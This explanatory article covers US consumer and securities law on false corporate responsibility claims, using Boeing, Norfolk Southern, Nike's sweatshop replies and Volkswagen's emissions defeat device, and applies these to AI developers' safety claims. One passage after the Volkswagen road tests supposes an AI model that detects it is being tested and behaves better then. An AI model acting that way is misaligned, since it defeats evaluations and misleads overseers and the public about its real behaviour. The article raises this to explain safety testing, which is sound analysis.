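# Legal liability for false claims of corporate responsibility, from greenwashing to AI safety

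## When a claim of responsibility becomes a legal matter

A prosocial claim is a company's public statement that its products or conduct serve the environment, workers, fairness or safety. For example, an airline may describe its flights as sustainable, or an artificial intelligence (AI) company may tell the public that it checks its models for danger. Most prosocial claims never reach a court, including many that critics think untrue. Since the late 1990s, however, regulators, investors and customers have brought cases over claims about the factories that make running shoes, the exhaust of diesel cars, the safety of a mining company's dams and, more recently, the abilities and dangers of AI systems.

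Greenwashing is a false or misleading claim of environmental benefit or performance. AI washing is a false or misleading claim about whether a firm uses AI or what its AI can do. AI washing often exaggerates technical ability without claiming any social benefit, but regulators use the same legal tools against it as against greenwashing. An AI safety claim is a developer's statement, true or false, about the dangers of its AI systems or the measures it takes against them.

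A company can misstate the properties of its product, its own internal practice, or its future conduct. The type of claim determines who can check it. Anyone with a tire and the right equipment can test whether it stops sooner on a wet road. Evidence of whether the manufacturer inspects every tire is usually in the company's files, and outsiders depend on a whistleblower, a leak or a legal demand to see it. If the company promises to inspect every tire from next year, only evidence that the speaker did not mean it can contradict the promise on the day it is made. AI safety claims come in all these forms, but many concern internal practice, such as which tests a developer ran and what it did with the results.

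### Deceiving customers and deceiving investors

No general rule of US law forbids a company to say untrue things about itself. Liability depends on whom the statement reached and what that person was deciding. The main laws that apply to prosocial claims are consumer protection law, which protects people deciding what to buy, and securities law, which protects people deciding where to invest.

The main federal consumer provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces and which declares unfair or deceptive practices unlawful. The *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983), still the standard US text, drew three elements of deception from earlier decisions: a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead; the consumer it is likely to mislead must be acting reasonably in the circumstances; and it must be material, meaning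 likely to affect what that consumer chooses or does about the product. The FTC need not show that the seller intended to deceive or that the claim actually fooled anyone. A claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. Private customers cannot sue under Section 5. They and state attorneys general use state statutes such as California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bars unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. These consumer laws apply to commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects less than political speech. The two proved hard to tell apart when Nike answered critics of its factories.

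The central rule for investors is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948), forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if that makes other statements misleading. Investors who sue must prove more than the FTC. In *College Retirement Equities Fund v. The Boeing Company* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois listed the elements: a false or misleading statement, materiality, scienter (knowledge that the statement is false, or recklessness about it), a connection to a trade in which investors relied on the statement, and economic loss that the statement caused.

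| | Consumer deception (Section 5) | Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | A reasonable consumer, or a reasonable member of the group that the advertisement targets | A reasonable investor |
| Falsity | The overall impression is likely to mislead | The statement is untrue, or misleading because of what it leaves out |
| Materiality | The claim is likely to affect a choice about the product; the FTC presumes this for express claims and usually for safety | A reasonable investor would probably see the fact as changing the total mix of information |
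| State of mind | None required | Scienter |
| Who may sue | The FTC; customers and state attorneys general under state law | Investors who traded; the SEC |
| What they can win | An order to stop; sometimes refunds, damages or penalties | Damages for the loss caused; for the SEC, penalties and orders |

The Boeing case shows how much the state-of-mind requirement matters. Investors sued over 341 statements about the 737 MAX, an airliner model that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, and over a door plug that blew off another 737 MAX in January 2024. After the crashes, Boeing announced new safety and reporting processes. Judge Manish Shah agreed that these announcements were materially misleading to the extent that the processes existed in name only, but he dismissed the claims because the complaint did not show that the executives knew. The investors relied on safety problems being pervasive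 and did not allege that the defendants knew of the specific problems, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the ruling, *Northern District Of Illinois Narrows Securities Fraud Class Action* (2026).

A narrower set of claims survived. After the first crash, Boeing had told pilots that existing procedures could deal with its faulty flight-control software. The complaint alleged that investigators were briefing the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, every day on findings that contradicted this. On this reasoning, a chief executive is harder to sue if he is told nothing about a failing safety programme than if he asks for daily reports.

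The SEC can have less to prove, because some of the antifraud provisions it enforces require only negligence. The SEC (2022) used these provisions against Boeing and Muilenburg over their assurances after the crashes. Boeing settled for $200 million and Muilenburg for $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

The two bodies of law also provide different remedies. According to an outline that the advertisers' trade association ANA (2024) wrote for its members, an advertiser that loses a challenge will most likely have to change its advertisements, and in some cases will pay damages, penalties or refunds. Investors recover for a fall in the price of what they bought, and they must link that fall to disclosure of the truth. For Boeing's statements about pilot procedures, Judge Shah accepted only one such disclosure, the release of messages in which the company's chief technical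 pilot for the 737 wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A company may owe nothing under Rule 10b-5 for a false claim that never moves a share price, however many people believed it.

### Vague praise, missing facts and opinions

Much of what companies publish about their values is puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In *Ohio Carpenters Pension Fund v. Norfolk Southern Corp* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied this idea to a railway whose train had crashed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 while carrying hazardous materials. The company had told buyers of its notes, a form of debt, that "safety is a way of life" there. The judges held that no investor would rely on such a general statement, even if the railway knew it was making its operations less safe at the time. The investors argued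 that safety matters more than usual to a firm that must carry dangerous cargo. The judges answered that this argument confuses the importance of a subject with the materiality of a statement about it. The order sets no precedent, but it follows earlier decisions that do.

The same court of appeals had drawn a similar line in *Singh v. Cigna*, a 2019 ruling on an insurer's statements about compliance. According to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Holds That Issuer's Alleged Statements Concerning Its Regulatory Compliance Efforts*, the court treated the company's code of ethics as textbook puffery but accepted that a company which describes its compliance mechanisms "in confident detail" may be giving investors an assurance they can sue over. But Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen, writing about the aftermath of *Singh*, pointed to other federal courts that let suits over codes of conduct go ahead, and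 to a $240 million settlement by Signet Jewelers.

Courts have not settled how vague an assurance must be to escape liability, and judges have disagreed even about the same sentence. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC cited this statement when it charged the company with misleading investors. In 2024 a judge in Illinois, hearing another suit, found that "the airplane is safe" could support a claim because investors might take it for the result of Boeing's internal investigation, according to A&O Shearman's *Illinois District Court Narrows Claims In Putative Class Action Against Airplane Manufacturer* (2024). In 2026 Judge Shah, of the same court, held both sentences immaterial because investors knew that a plane had crashed and would expect executives to sound optimistic. The SEC's settlement does not resolve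 the disagreement, because no court tested the agency's theory.

Consumer law protects vague safety claims less. The FTC does not pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, but it judges an advertisement as a whole. In the late 1960s the tire maker Firestone advertised "The Safe Tire" and described its inspections and its "rugged tests". Both sides agreed that Firestone had used due care and the best methods known to the industry, and that no known method could keep every defective tire from reaching a buyer. The FTC still found the advertisement deceptive. Circuit Judge Edwards (1973), in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, upheld the finding. He conceded that the text contained some puffing, but in Firestone's own survey 15.3% of tire buyers took it to mean that the tire was free of any defect or safe however they used it.

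The same judgment upheld the FTC on a second Firestone advertisement, which claimed that a wide tire would "stop 25% quicker". Firestone's test consisted of ten runs on one wet, smooth concrete surface at 15 miles an hour, in which the wide tire stopped in 29.8% less distance on average than a narrower Firestone tire. Edwards was not at all sure that the claim was false, but it was deceptive because one test on one surface could not support a claim about roads in general. The FTC requires advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, which it calls substantiation. In a later policy statement, the FTC (1984) explained that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it, and that an advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have at least the proof it advertises. Evidence found afterwards may persuade the FTC not to sue, but it does not undo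 the violation.

A company can also mislead with true sentences. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths, which leave out a critical qualification, from pure omissions, where a company says nothing. Rule 10b-5(b), the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misstatements, covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Mann's *Justices limit securities liability for omission of material facts* quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Not telling his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth. Under this rule, a developer with a bad test result is therefore safer staying silent than giving a partial account, even if another SEC regulation requires disclosure. The SEC can still act against the breach of that other regulation.

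Opinions and promises have their own rules. In *Omnicare*, a case about securities offering documents, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that a company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about its knowledge or inquiry that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The FTC takes a similar view of opinions in advertising, and generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact. It may therefore be more likely to treat "We believe our model is safe" as a factual claim when it comes from the model's developer than when it comes from a reseller.

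US securities law has a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, including promises. It protects a company if the statement came with meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiffs cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Proof of recklessness is not enough. The safe harbour covered several of Boeing's statements about what it "will" do for safety and quality. In consumer law, by contrast, the FTC counts failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice.

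### One claim in three wordings

Suppose an AI developer sells subscriptions to the public and shares to investors. It has released five models and tested four of them. A report in its files shows that one of the four failed, but the company released it anyway.

The company could announce, "We care about safety." Nothing in the files squarely contradicts this. Investors would probably lose, as the railway's investors did, even if they proved that the executives did not care at all. The FTC would find no objective claim for the company to substantiate. The risk grows if the sentence appears above a paragraph about rigorous testing, because the FTC would then read the two together, as it did with Firestone.

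"We test every model before release" is a statement about internal practice, and it is false because the company did not test its fifth model. The FTC would presume the claim material because it is express and because it concerns safety. The company needed a record of tests for all five models before it published the sentence, and an honest mistake by the marketing department would be no defence. Investors would also have to show that the speaker knew of the untested model or was reckless about it, that a reasonable investor would care, and that they lost money when the news came out.

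The case is harder if the fifth model did get a test, but the test lasted only an hour and could not have found anything. Norfolk Southern had advertised its hands-on training, which the investors' complaint called a cram course. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reasoned that this only confirmed that a training programme existed, so the statement was not false. Judge Shah was more willing to consider whether safety processes had any substance, and called those that existed "in name only" misleading. Advertising a sham test to customers would therefore be risky, because they judge by the overall impression. In an investor suit, the treatment of a sham test would depend a good deal on the court.

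"No model has failed our tests" is the most open to legal challenge of the three statements, because a single document recording a failure would disprove it. That document would have a date, an author and recipients, and if the executive who made the statement is among them, investors have the evidence of knowledge that most of the claims against Boeing lacked. The statement also implies to customers that the models are safe, and the company must have test results good enough to support that conclusion. Rewording the tests would not necessarily protect the company. A developer that sets no pass mark can truthfully report that no model has failed, but this is a half-truth if it doesn't tell customers that there was no pass mark.

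Liability rises along this series because each wording is true in fewer circumstances than the one before. A precise claim gives listeners something to rely on, so the company cannot defend it as puffery, and investigators can use it to identify which records to request. However, precision adds legal risk only if the claim is untrue. Norfolk Southern also stated that its board had set up a safety committee in 2020. The investors did not allege that the committee did not exist or did no work, and that part of their case failed.

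A company with something to hide therefore has good reason to stay vague, as long as vague statements still attract customers or investors, or placate its critics. If it makes a precise false claim, its expected loss depends on the chance that someone exposes the falsehood and can prove the case, and on the size of the legal sanction. Where that loss exceeds the gain, a precise safety claim becomes a costly signal, which listeners can believe because the company would lose by faking it.

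## Nike's replies to its sweatshop critics

In the late 1990s the shoe company Nike answered accusations about its Asian suppliers with letters, press releases and newspaper advertisements. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued, alleging that many of the answers were false. His case depended on whether a company's reply to its critics counts as advertising. If it does, a state can penalise false statements in it even if they were honest mistakes. If the reply is part of public debate, the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, gives the company much more protection for errors.

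Subcontractors in China, Vietnam and Indonesia made most of Nike's products. Beginning with a report on the television programme *48 Hours* in October 1996, journalists and campaigners alleged that these factories paid less than the local minimum wage, forced people to work overtime, and exposed them to abuse and toxic chemicals. According to the California Supreme Court's summary of the complaint in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002), Nike replied that its suppliers obeyed local laws on pay, hours and safety. It also said that workers earned double the local minimum wage on average and received free meals and health care. In 1997 Nike hired Andrew Young, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, to inspect factories, and bought full-page advertisements to publicise his favourable report.

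Nike already had a report with worse findings, an audit that the accounting firm Ernst & Young (1997) had sent it in January 1997. The audit covered a factory near Ho Chi Minh City with about 10,000 workers. Local health officials had measured toluene, a toxic solvent, at 6 to 177 times the permitted level in several sections. More than half the employees in the sections that used chemicals wore no masks or gloves. The auditors also noted 48 cases of people working beyond the maximum hours.

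A disgruntled Nike employee gave the audit to Dara O'Rourke, a consultant who inspected Vietnamese factories for a UN agency, and a campaign group passed it to the press. *Nike Shoe Plant in Vietnam Is Called Unsafe for Workers* (Greenhouse, 1997) contrasted the audit's findings with the Young advertisements, published five months earlier. Young had not visited this factory. Nike answered that the audit proved its monitoring worked and that it had since cut the working week there from 65 hours to 45. Nike's labour practices manager in Vietnam conceded that nobody had measured whether the chemical levels were now legal.

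The audit supported some of what Nike had said. The workers whose pay the auditors checked earned more than the local minimum, and the auditors wrote that the factory complied with Nike's code of conduct, though that is hard to reconcile with their other findings. The press also made mistakes. Greenhouse reported that 77% of the factory's employees had respiratory problems, but the figure in the audit came from a health check of 165 workers in three sections.

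### Kasky's lawsuit

In *Commercial Speech v. Free Speech* (Whitehead, 2003), Kasky said the newspaper story prompted him to call a lawyer. In April 1998 he sued under the UCL and California's False Advertising Law, which forbids sellers from making sales statements that they know, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading. He did not claim that Nike had harmed him. At the time, both statutes let anyone sue on behalf of the general public. He asked the court to make Nike give up money it had gained through the statements and pay for a campaign to correct them. He thought Nike's competitors ran sweatshops too, but he did not sue them because they had not claimed otherwise.

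The suit rested on nine documents, including a letter to university presidents and athletic directors, a 30-page illustrated pamphlet, press releases and a letter to the editor of *The New York Times*. Nike argued that the First Amendment barred the suit whether or not the statements were true. A trial court agreed and dismissed the suit, and a court of appeal upheld the dismissal. In 2002 the California Supreme Court reversed that decision by four votes to three.

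### Speaker, audience and content

Commercial speech has no First Amendment protection if it is false or misleading. Its core is speech that proposes a sale, but the U.S. Supreme Court had never drawn its outer boundary. Justice Kennard, writing for the California majority, offered a test for use only with laws against false advertising and similar deception. It has three elements:

- **Speaker:** someone who makes, distributes or sells goods or services, or who acts for such a business.
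- **Audience:** actual or potential customers, or people such as reporters and reviewers who are likely to pass the message on to customers or influence them.
- **Content:** factual statements about the speaker's own products, services or operations, made to promote sales.

Nike sold shoes, and university athletic departments bought them in bulk, so its letter to universities went directly to customers. The press releases and letters to newspapers addressed the public, but Kasky had attached one in which Nike's communications director encouraged shoppers, "during the shopping season", to remember Nike's lead in improving factory conditions. The statements about wages, hours and air quality were factual claims about Nike's own operations. Kennard rejected the idea that advertising covers only price and quality. A statement that union workers picked a shop's cherries is commercial speech, she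 wrote, if it is likely to influence people to buy the cherries.

She held sellers to a stricter standard mainly because they can check facts about their own business more easily than a journalist can check a news story, and because the profit motive makes them unlikely to stop talking for fear of a lawsuit. Nike kept full protection for its opinions on globalisation and on how far American companies should answer for foreign factories. The court did not decide whether Nike had said anything false, because at this stage it had to assume that Kasky's allegations were true.

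### The dissenters' complaint about unequal rules

Justice Chin objected that the ruling handicapped one side of a debate. People who accused Nike of "slavery" had full First Amendment protection, while Nike faced a lawsuit if any fact in its answer was wrong. To win a suit against a critic who repeated the mistaken 77% figure, Nike would have had to prove that the critic knew it was false or was reckless about it. But a Californian who had never bought Nike's shoes could have sued the company over an equally innocent mistake in its reply.

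Justice Brown argued that Nike's labour practices were themselves the public issue, so the company could not join the debate without describing its factories. She also thought the test would turn all corporate speech into commercial speech, because anything that improves a company's reputation helps it sell. Kennard replied that no law forced Nike to mix facts about its factories with opinions about globalisation, and that the state was suppressing false statements of fact, not a point of view.

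Kennard had the better argument about facts that Nike could look up. Nike had the audit for ten months before the public saw it, and its critics learned of it only through a leak. Her argument was weaker for sweeping statements about some 150 factories that other companies owned, where even a careful buyer would miss some violations. The dissenters' argument was also weaker for a company that lies deliberately, because the precedents Brown relied on allow penalties for falsehoods on public issues if the speaker knew they were probably false. The two sides therefore disagreed most about honest and careless mistakes.

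Kennard's prediction that Nike would keep talking did not hold up well. Nike told the U.S. Supreme Court that because of the lawsuit it had withheld its annual corporate responsibility report and refused dozens of invitations to speak on the subject. Nike had a motive to exaggerate these effects while it was being sued, but it did withhold the report. A shoe company has to advertise its shoes, but it can sell them without publishing responsibility reports. How much the public loses from this silence depends on how accurate the reports would have been.

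### Dismissal and settlement

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in January 2003 to hear Nike's appeal. In June, after receiving 34 briefs and hearing oral argument, it dismissed the case in a single sentence as "improvidently granted", meaning that the Court should not have taken it. The New York Times pointed out that the case had been at the same procedural stage in January. Justice Stevens gave his reasons in an opinion published with the order, *Nike, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Marc Kasky* (2003). He wrote that the California courts had not reached a final judgment, because the trial was still to come. He also wrote that Kasky had suffered no injury that would let him sue in a federal court, and that the ruling against Nike only allowed the case to proceed. He also thought that new and difficult constitutional questions should wait until a trial had established the facts.

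Justice Breyer, with Justice O'Connor, wanted to decide the case and thought Nike would probably win. He described the letter to universities as a mixture of commerce and public debate. His main objection was that California had let "a purely ideological plaintiff" who had lost nothing bring a political dispute into court, without the practical limits that restrain a public agency. The Department of Justice had raised the same issue in its brief. The objection is much weaker when a state attorney general sues.

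Nike and Kasky settled in September 2003. Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a non-profit that monitors factories, and to keep spending at least $500,000 over two years on its education and loan programmes for workers. Nike (2003) stressed in the joint announcement that it admitted no liability and that no court had ruled on the truth of its statements. It also said it would not publish its responsibility report for 2002, because of the remaining legal risk.

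The payment equalled a little over an hour of Nike's $10.7 billion in annual sales. The announced terms included no refunds for customers. The Fair Labor Association (2003) alone decided how to spend its money, but Nike was one of its participating companies, and dues from the companies it monitored paid part of its costs. Nike's shares fell 11 cents to $55.68 on the day of the announcement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nike Settles Lawsuit Over Labor Claims*. The legal fees and five years of bad publicity may well have cost the company more than the settlement. Kasky's lawyer said that Nike had made many changes in its factories and that his side was glad to keep the California ruling. A lawyer for Nike said the company would have had to lose at trial and on appeal before it could take the free-speech question back to the U.S. Supreme Court.

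### Later limits on lawsuits and on forced disclosure

Californian voters dealt with part of Breyer's objection in November 2004. They passed Proposition 64 with 58.94% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 64 (2004)*. Kasky could not bring the same suit under the new law. A private person can now sue under the UCL only after suffering an injury and losing "money or property" because of the unfair practice, in the words the California Supreme Court quoted in *Californians etc. v. Mervyns*. The official ballot summary, *Limits on Private Enforcement of Unfair Business Competition Laws*, states that only the attorney general and local public prosecutors may sue on behalf of the general public.

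A disappointed customer could still sue. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A.", the California Supreme Court considered what counts as losing money. The law firm Mayer Brown (2011) explains that buyers may sue if a deceptive label or advertisement influenced their purchase, even if the product was worth what they paid. Someone who chose Nike shoes because of a false statement about factory conditions would therefore have a case. A user of a free AI chatbot would find it harder to show a loss of money, but public prosecutors don't have to show one, which matters for California's 2026 suit against OpenAI.

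Companies still had an incentive to say nothing after Proposition 64. Legislators can respond by requiring companies to disclose information, but this raises a separate First Amendment objection, because freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the U.S. Supreme Court has allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising if this reasonably serves to prevent deception. Other disclosure requirements may have to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must have a compelling aim and use the least restrictive means of achieving it.

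In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California disclosure law. The law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. The state called this a transparency measure, but the judges held that the reports were probably not commercial speech, since they proposed no sale and made companies take positions on politically contested subjects. They applied strict scrutiny and told the trial court to block those provisions while the case continued. By this reasoning, a state is on safer legal ground if it requires an AI developer to describe the tests it runs, as California's SB 53 partly does, than if it requires the developer's opinion on a disputed danger.

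### An AI company answers its critics

Suppose researchers accuse an AI developer of rushing out a dangerous model. The developer replies on its blog: "We tested this model for six weeks, and outside experts tested it too. We found no evidence that it could help anyone build a biological weapon. Slowing down would let less careful companies take the lead."

The developer sells subscriptions, so it is a commercial speaker, but whether its audience is commercial is open to dispute. A plaintiff would argue that customers read the blog, that journalists repeat it, and that businesses ask about safety before they sign a contract. A sales email linking to the post would be useful evidence, like Nike's letter about the shopping season. The developer would answer that it wrote for scientists and for lawmakers considering new rules, and that few people choose a chatbot based on its biological risks.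 Kennard wrote that advertising aimed mainly at buyers stays commercial even if the company also hopes to influence lawmakers, but she did not decide what happens when lawmakers are the main audience.

A court would probably consider the content of each sentence separately. The statements about the six weeks and the outside experts are factual claims about the company's own operations, much like claims about wages and working hours, and the developer can check them against its records. The sentence about slowing down is an opinion on policy and is fully protected.

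The sentence about biological weapons is harder. The developer would call it a scientific judgment in an unsettled field, where a company can't look up the truth. It could cite a 1994 federal ruling, on which Brown relied, that protected a publisher's articles and press releases about the merits of its own journals. The plaintiff would cite a 1977 case on which Kennard relied. An egg producers' trade association had responded to bad publicity by denying that scientific evidence linked eggs to heart disease, and a federal appeals court let the FTC treat the denial as advertising. The plaintiff could add that "we found no evidence" describes the developer's own results. If one of its tests did find such evidence, the sentence was false when the company published it, whatever scientists later conclude about the danger.

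A California state court would start from *Kasky* and would probably let a claim about the sentences on testing go ahead. A federal court would not have to accept Kennard's reading of the First Amendment. The developer would have good reason to contest the First Amendment question first, because winning on it would end the lawsuit before the plaintiff could demand its test records. Kasky suspected that Nike had raised its free-speech defence for the same reason.

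## Volkswagen's "clean diesel" and the FTC's rules for environmental claims

The case against Volkswagen grew out of measurements that university engineers took on public roads. It didn't need a leaked audit, as Kasky's case had, because outsiders could drive and test the cars that Volkswagen's claims described. From late 2008 to late 2015, Volkswagen and its Audi brand sold or leased more than 550,000 "Clean Diesel" cars in the United States. Each contained illegal software that kept pollution within the legal limit only during official tests. NPR (2020) described the FTC's resulting lawsuit as the largest false-advertising action in the agency's history.

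The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog, childhood asthma and premature death. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2017) quotes dozens of Volkswagen's claims about them. Some were vague, such as a 2010 Super Bowl commercial in which "Green Police" arrest people for using plastic bags and overheating a Jacuzzi, but wave an Audi through a roadblock because it is a clean diesel. Other claims could be checked. Volkswagen wrote that its technology cut nitrogen oxides by up to 90%, that its diesels emitted less of them than comparable petrol cars, and that they "meet the strictest EPA [Environmental Protection Agency] standards in the U.S." It also promised a high resale value.

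Volkswagen aimed much of this advertising at "environmentally-conscious" buyers. Its marketers had concluded that these buyers persuaded themselves to buy lesser cars to feel responsible. The company would therefore have found it hard to argue later that emissions did not affect its customers' choices.

In a 2015 online video, a woman holds a white scarf to a Volkswagen's exhaust and shows that the scarf stays clean. Soot would mark the scarf, but nitrogen oxides are gases and would not. The soot filters in Volkswagen's diesels did work. The university engineers counted few particles from the two Volkswagens they tested, except while the filters were burning off collected soot. The demonstration could therefore have been genuine and still have misled viewers about the illegal nitrogen oxide emissions.

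### How the cars recognised a test

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the EPA to sell a new car model in the United States. The manufacturer submits its own emissions test results, and the EPA repeats the test itself if the engine design is new. Volkswagen knew in advance that the EPA at that time tested cars only in a laboratory, where it ran them through a fixed schedule of speeds on rollers, called a dynamometer.

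A fixed schedule is easy for software to recognise. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2016), filed under the Clean Air Act, the computer in cars with two-litre engines monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure, and how long the engine had been running. If the readings matched an official test, the computer used settings that Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", and the car met the limit. At all other times it used a "road calibration" that weakened the pollution controls. US law calls such software a defeat device. About 80,000 cars with three-litre engines had a similar one.

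According to the FTC, Volkswagen gained a more powerful and durable engine from the settings its cars used on the road. It could have honestly sold a car with less performance, or one with dirtier exhaust in a place that allowed it. The software let it advertise both performance and cleanliness.

The software also made one of the advertised claims look true. Volkswagen held EPA certificates and described its cars as "certified for use in all 50 states". The Justice Department argued that a certificate covers only cars that match the design in the application. Volkswagen had left the software out of its applications, so on this argument the certificates did not cover the cars it sold.

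### The road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired West Virginia University's engine-emissions centre to find out how European diesel cars performed on American roads. The centre had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to its slides (CAFEE, 2019). Its engineers fitted three cars, two of them Volkswagens, with portable measuring equipment and drove them on highways, in cities and up and down hills in California. They also drove one of the Volkswagens, a Passat, nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. California's air regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), tested both Volkswagens in its laboratory.

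Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results for nitrogen oxides:

| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | Below the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Below the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads | Not tested |

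The laboratory results made a broken part an unlikely explanation, and the engineers had also scanned the cars for faults. Cold engines usually emit more nitrogen oxides, but these were already warm when the road tests began. The BMW showed that a diesel could meet the American limit on most of the routes.

The engineers had found a large gap between road and laboratory emissions that still had to be explained, but they did not accuse anyone of cheating. They identified the cars only by letter, suggested a technical reason for some of the Jetta's emissions, and warned against drawing conclusions about diesels in general from three vehicles.

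Volkswagen engineers heard the results at a conference in March 2014. The FTC alleged that the company had confirmed them itself by October, but when regulators asked, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled the cars for a software repair. CARB then retested repaired cars, on the road and in the laboratory, and found that most of the gap remained. In August 2015 the two regulators told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 two-litre diesels until it resolved the matter. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device within weeks.

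Volkswagen still did not mention the three-litre cars, about which one of its engineers had written, "They have not been caught." When the EPA accused the company over those cars on 2 November 2015, Volkswagen denied it, then admitted it three weeks later. The Justice Department put the three-litre cars' emissions at up to nine times the limit. The EPA's highest figure for the scandal as a whole, in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, is 40 times the emissions limit.

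Volkswagen kept advertising clean diesel throughout this period. It released the scarf video in 2015, after its own engineers had confirmed the excess emissions.

The EPA could not have found the problem by repeating its laboratory test, because the cars turned their pollution controls on during the test. The university could measure the cars under other conditions without Volkswagen's permission or files. Volkswagen confessed only about 18 months later, after a regulator had retested the cars and the company faced the threat of a year without new models to sell.

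The results of an AI safety test have the same weakness if the model can pick up signs that it is being tested and behaves better then, even if nobody programmed it to. A developer could truthfully report that its model had passed, while a claim about how the model behaves in ordinary use was false. A developer that advertises safe behaviour in ordinary use would need evidence from similar conditions, just as Firestone needed it for its claim about stopping distances.

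### The FTC's complaint and the payments

The FTC sued Volkswagen's American subsidiary in March 2016. It alleged that the company had deceived buyers about the cars' emissions, legal compliance, environmental friendliness and resale value, and had failed to disclose a device that would reduce their value. It also alleged that Volkswagen had given dealers the means to deceive customers by supplying them with the advertisements.

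The last charge was unfairness, which does not depend on advertising. Section 5 also forbids practices that cause substantial injury consumers cannot reasonably avoid, unless benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the injury. The FTC argued that selling a car with a hidden defeat device met this test, since no buyer could have known about the device. In January 2017, the FTC added Porsche's American subsidiary to the case and charged that company only with unfairness. A seller can therefore break Section 5 by hiding a serious defect, even if it has made no claim about it.

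Volkswagen settled, so no court ruled on the advertisements. Most owners could sell the car back or have it modified, with compensation either way. *Federal Trade Commission's Final Status Report on Consumer Compensation* (2020) reports that consumers had received more than $9.5 billion, and that 86.2% of owners who had this choice and completed a claim had returned their cars. The companies paid claims on more than 88% of the vehicles. The compensation covered the full retail value of the car, taxes, time spent shopping for a replacement, and the extra amount people had paid for clean emissions. Bosch, a supplier, paid consumers at least another $300 million.

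This money was separate from what Volkswagen owed for the pollution and for its crimes. The FTC announced the environmental spending alongside the first consumer settlement in 2016, and the Justice Department announced the penalties in January 2017.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Redress for buyers and lessees | More than $9.5 billion paid, of up to $11.5 billion available |
| Reducing pollution and investing in green vehicle technology | $4.7 billion |
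| Criminal penalty | $2.8 billion |
| Civil environmental, customs and financial claims | $1.5 billion |

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*. The company's lies to regulators were therefore a large part of the criminal case. Only the first row of the table shows compensation for people misled by the advertisements.

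Redress is usually a weak deterrent, because a company that only has to return what it gained, and has a fair chance of never getting caught, still profits from lying on average. Volkswagen's redress was much harsher. It came to roughly $19,000 for each car on which the companies paid a claim, and the cars had sold for about $28,000 on average, according to the FTC. A carmaker's profit is a small part of the price, so the redress alone probably cost more than the false claims had earned in the United States, even allowing for the value of the returned cars. Redress is unlikely to be this large in most cases, because few products are this expensive and few false claims spoil the whole product.

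### The Green Guides

The FTC's Green Guides give advice on how Section 5 applies to environmental marketing. The agency first issued them in 1992, as Trellis' *After years of pondering, FTC releases marketers' Green Guides* recounts, and last revised them in 2012. They lack the force of law, according to PolitiFact's *Red light on greenwashing*. The FTC cannot sue a company merely for ignoring them and has to show that the claim was deceptive. Private plaintiffs still cite them in court as a guide to what consumers understand, as they did in a greenwashing suit against Nike in May 2023.

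The Guides advise sellers not to use general claims such as "green" or "eco-friendly" without qualification, because hardly any seller could substantiate everything consumers may take them to mean. Consumers may think the product has many specific benefits, or even that it does no environmental harm at all. A seller may write "eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" if the recycled content is more than negligible and making the product that way does not cause other harm that outweighs the benefit. The Guides treat environmental seals similarly. CleanLink's *Federal Trade Commission Issues Revised "Green Guides"* explains that consumers are likely to read a seal as a general claim if it does not make clear why the product earned it.

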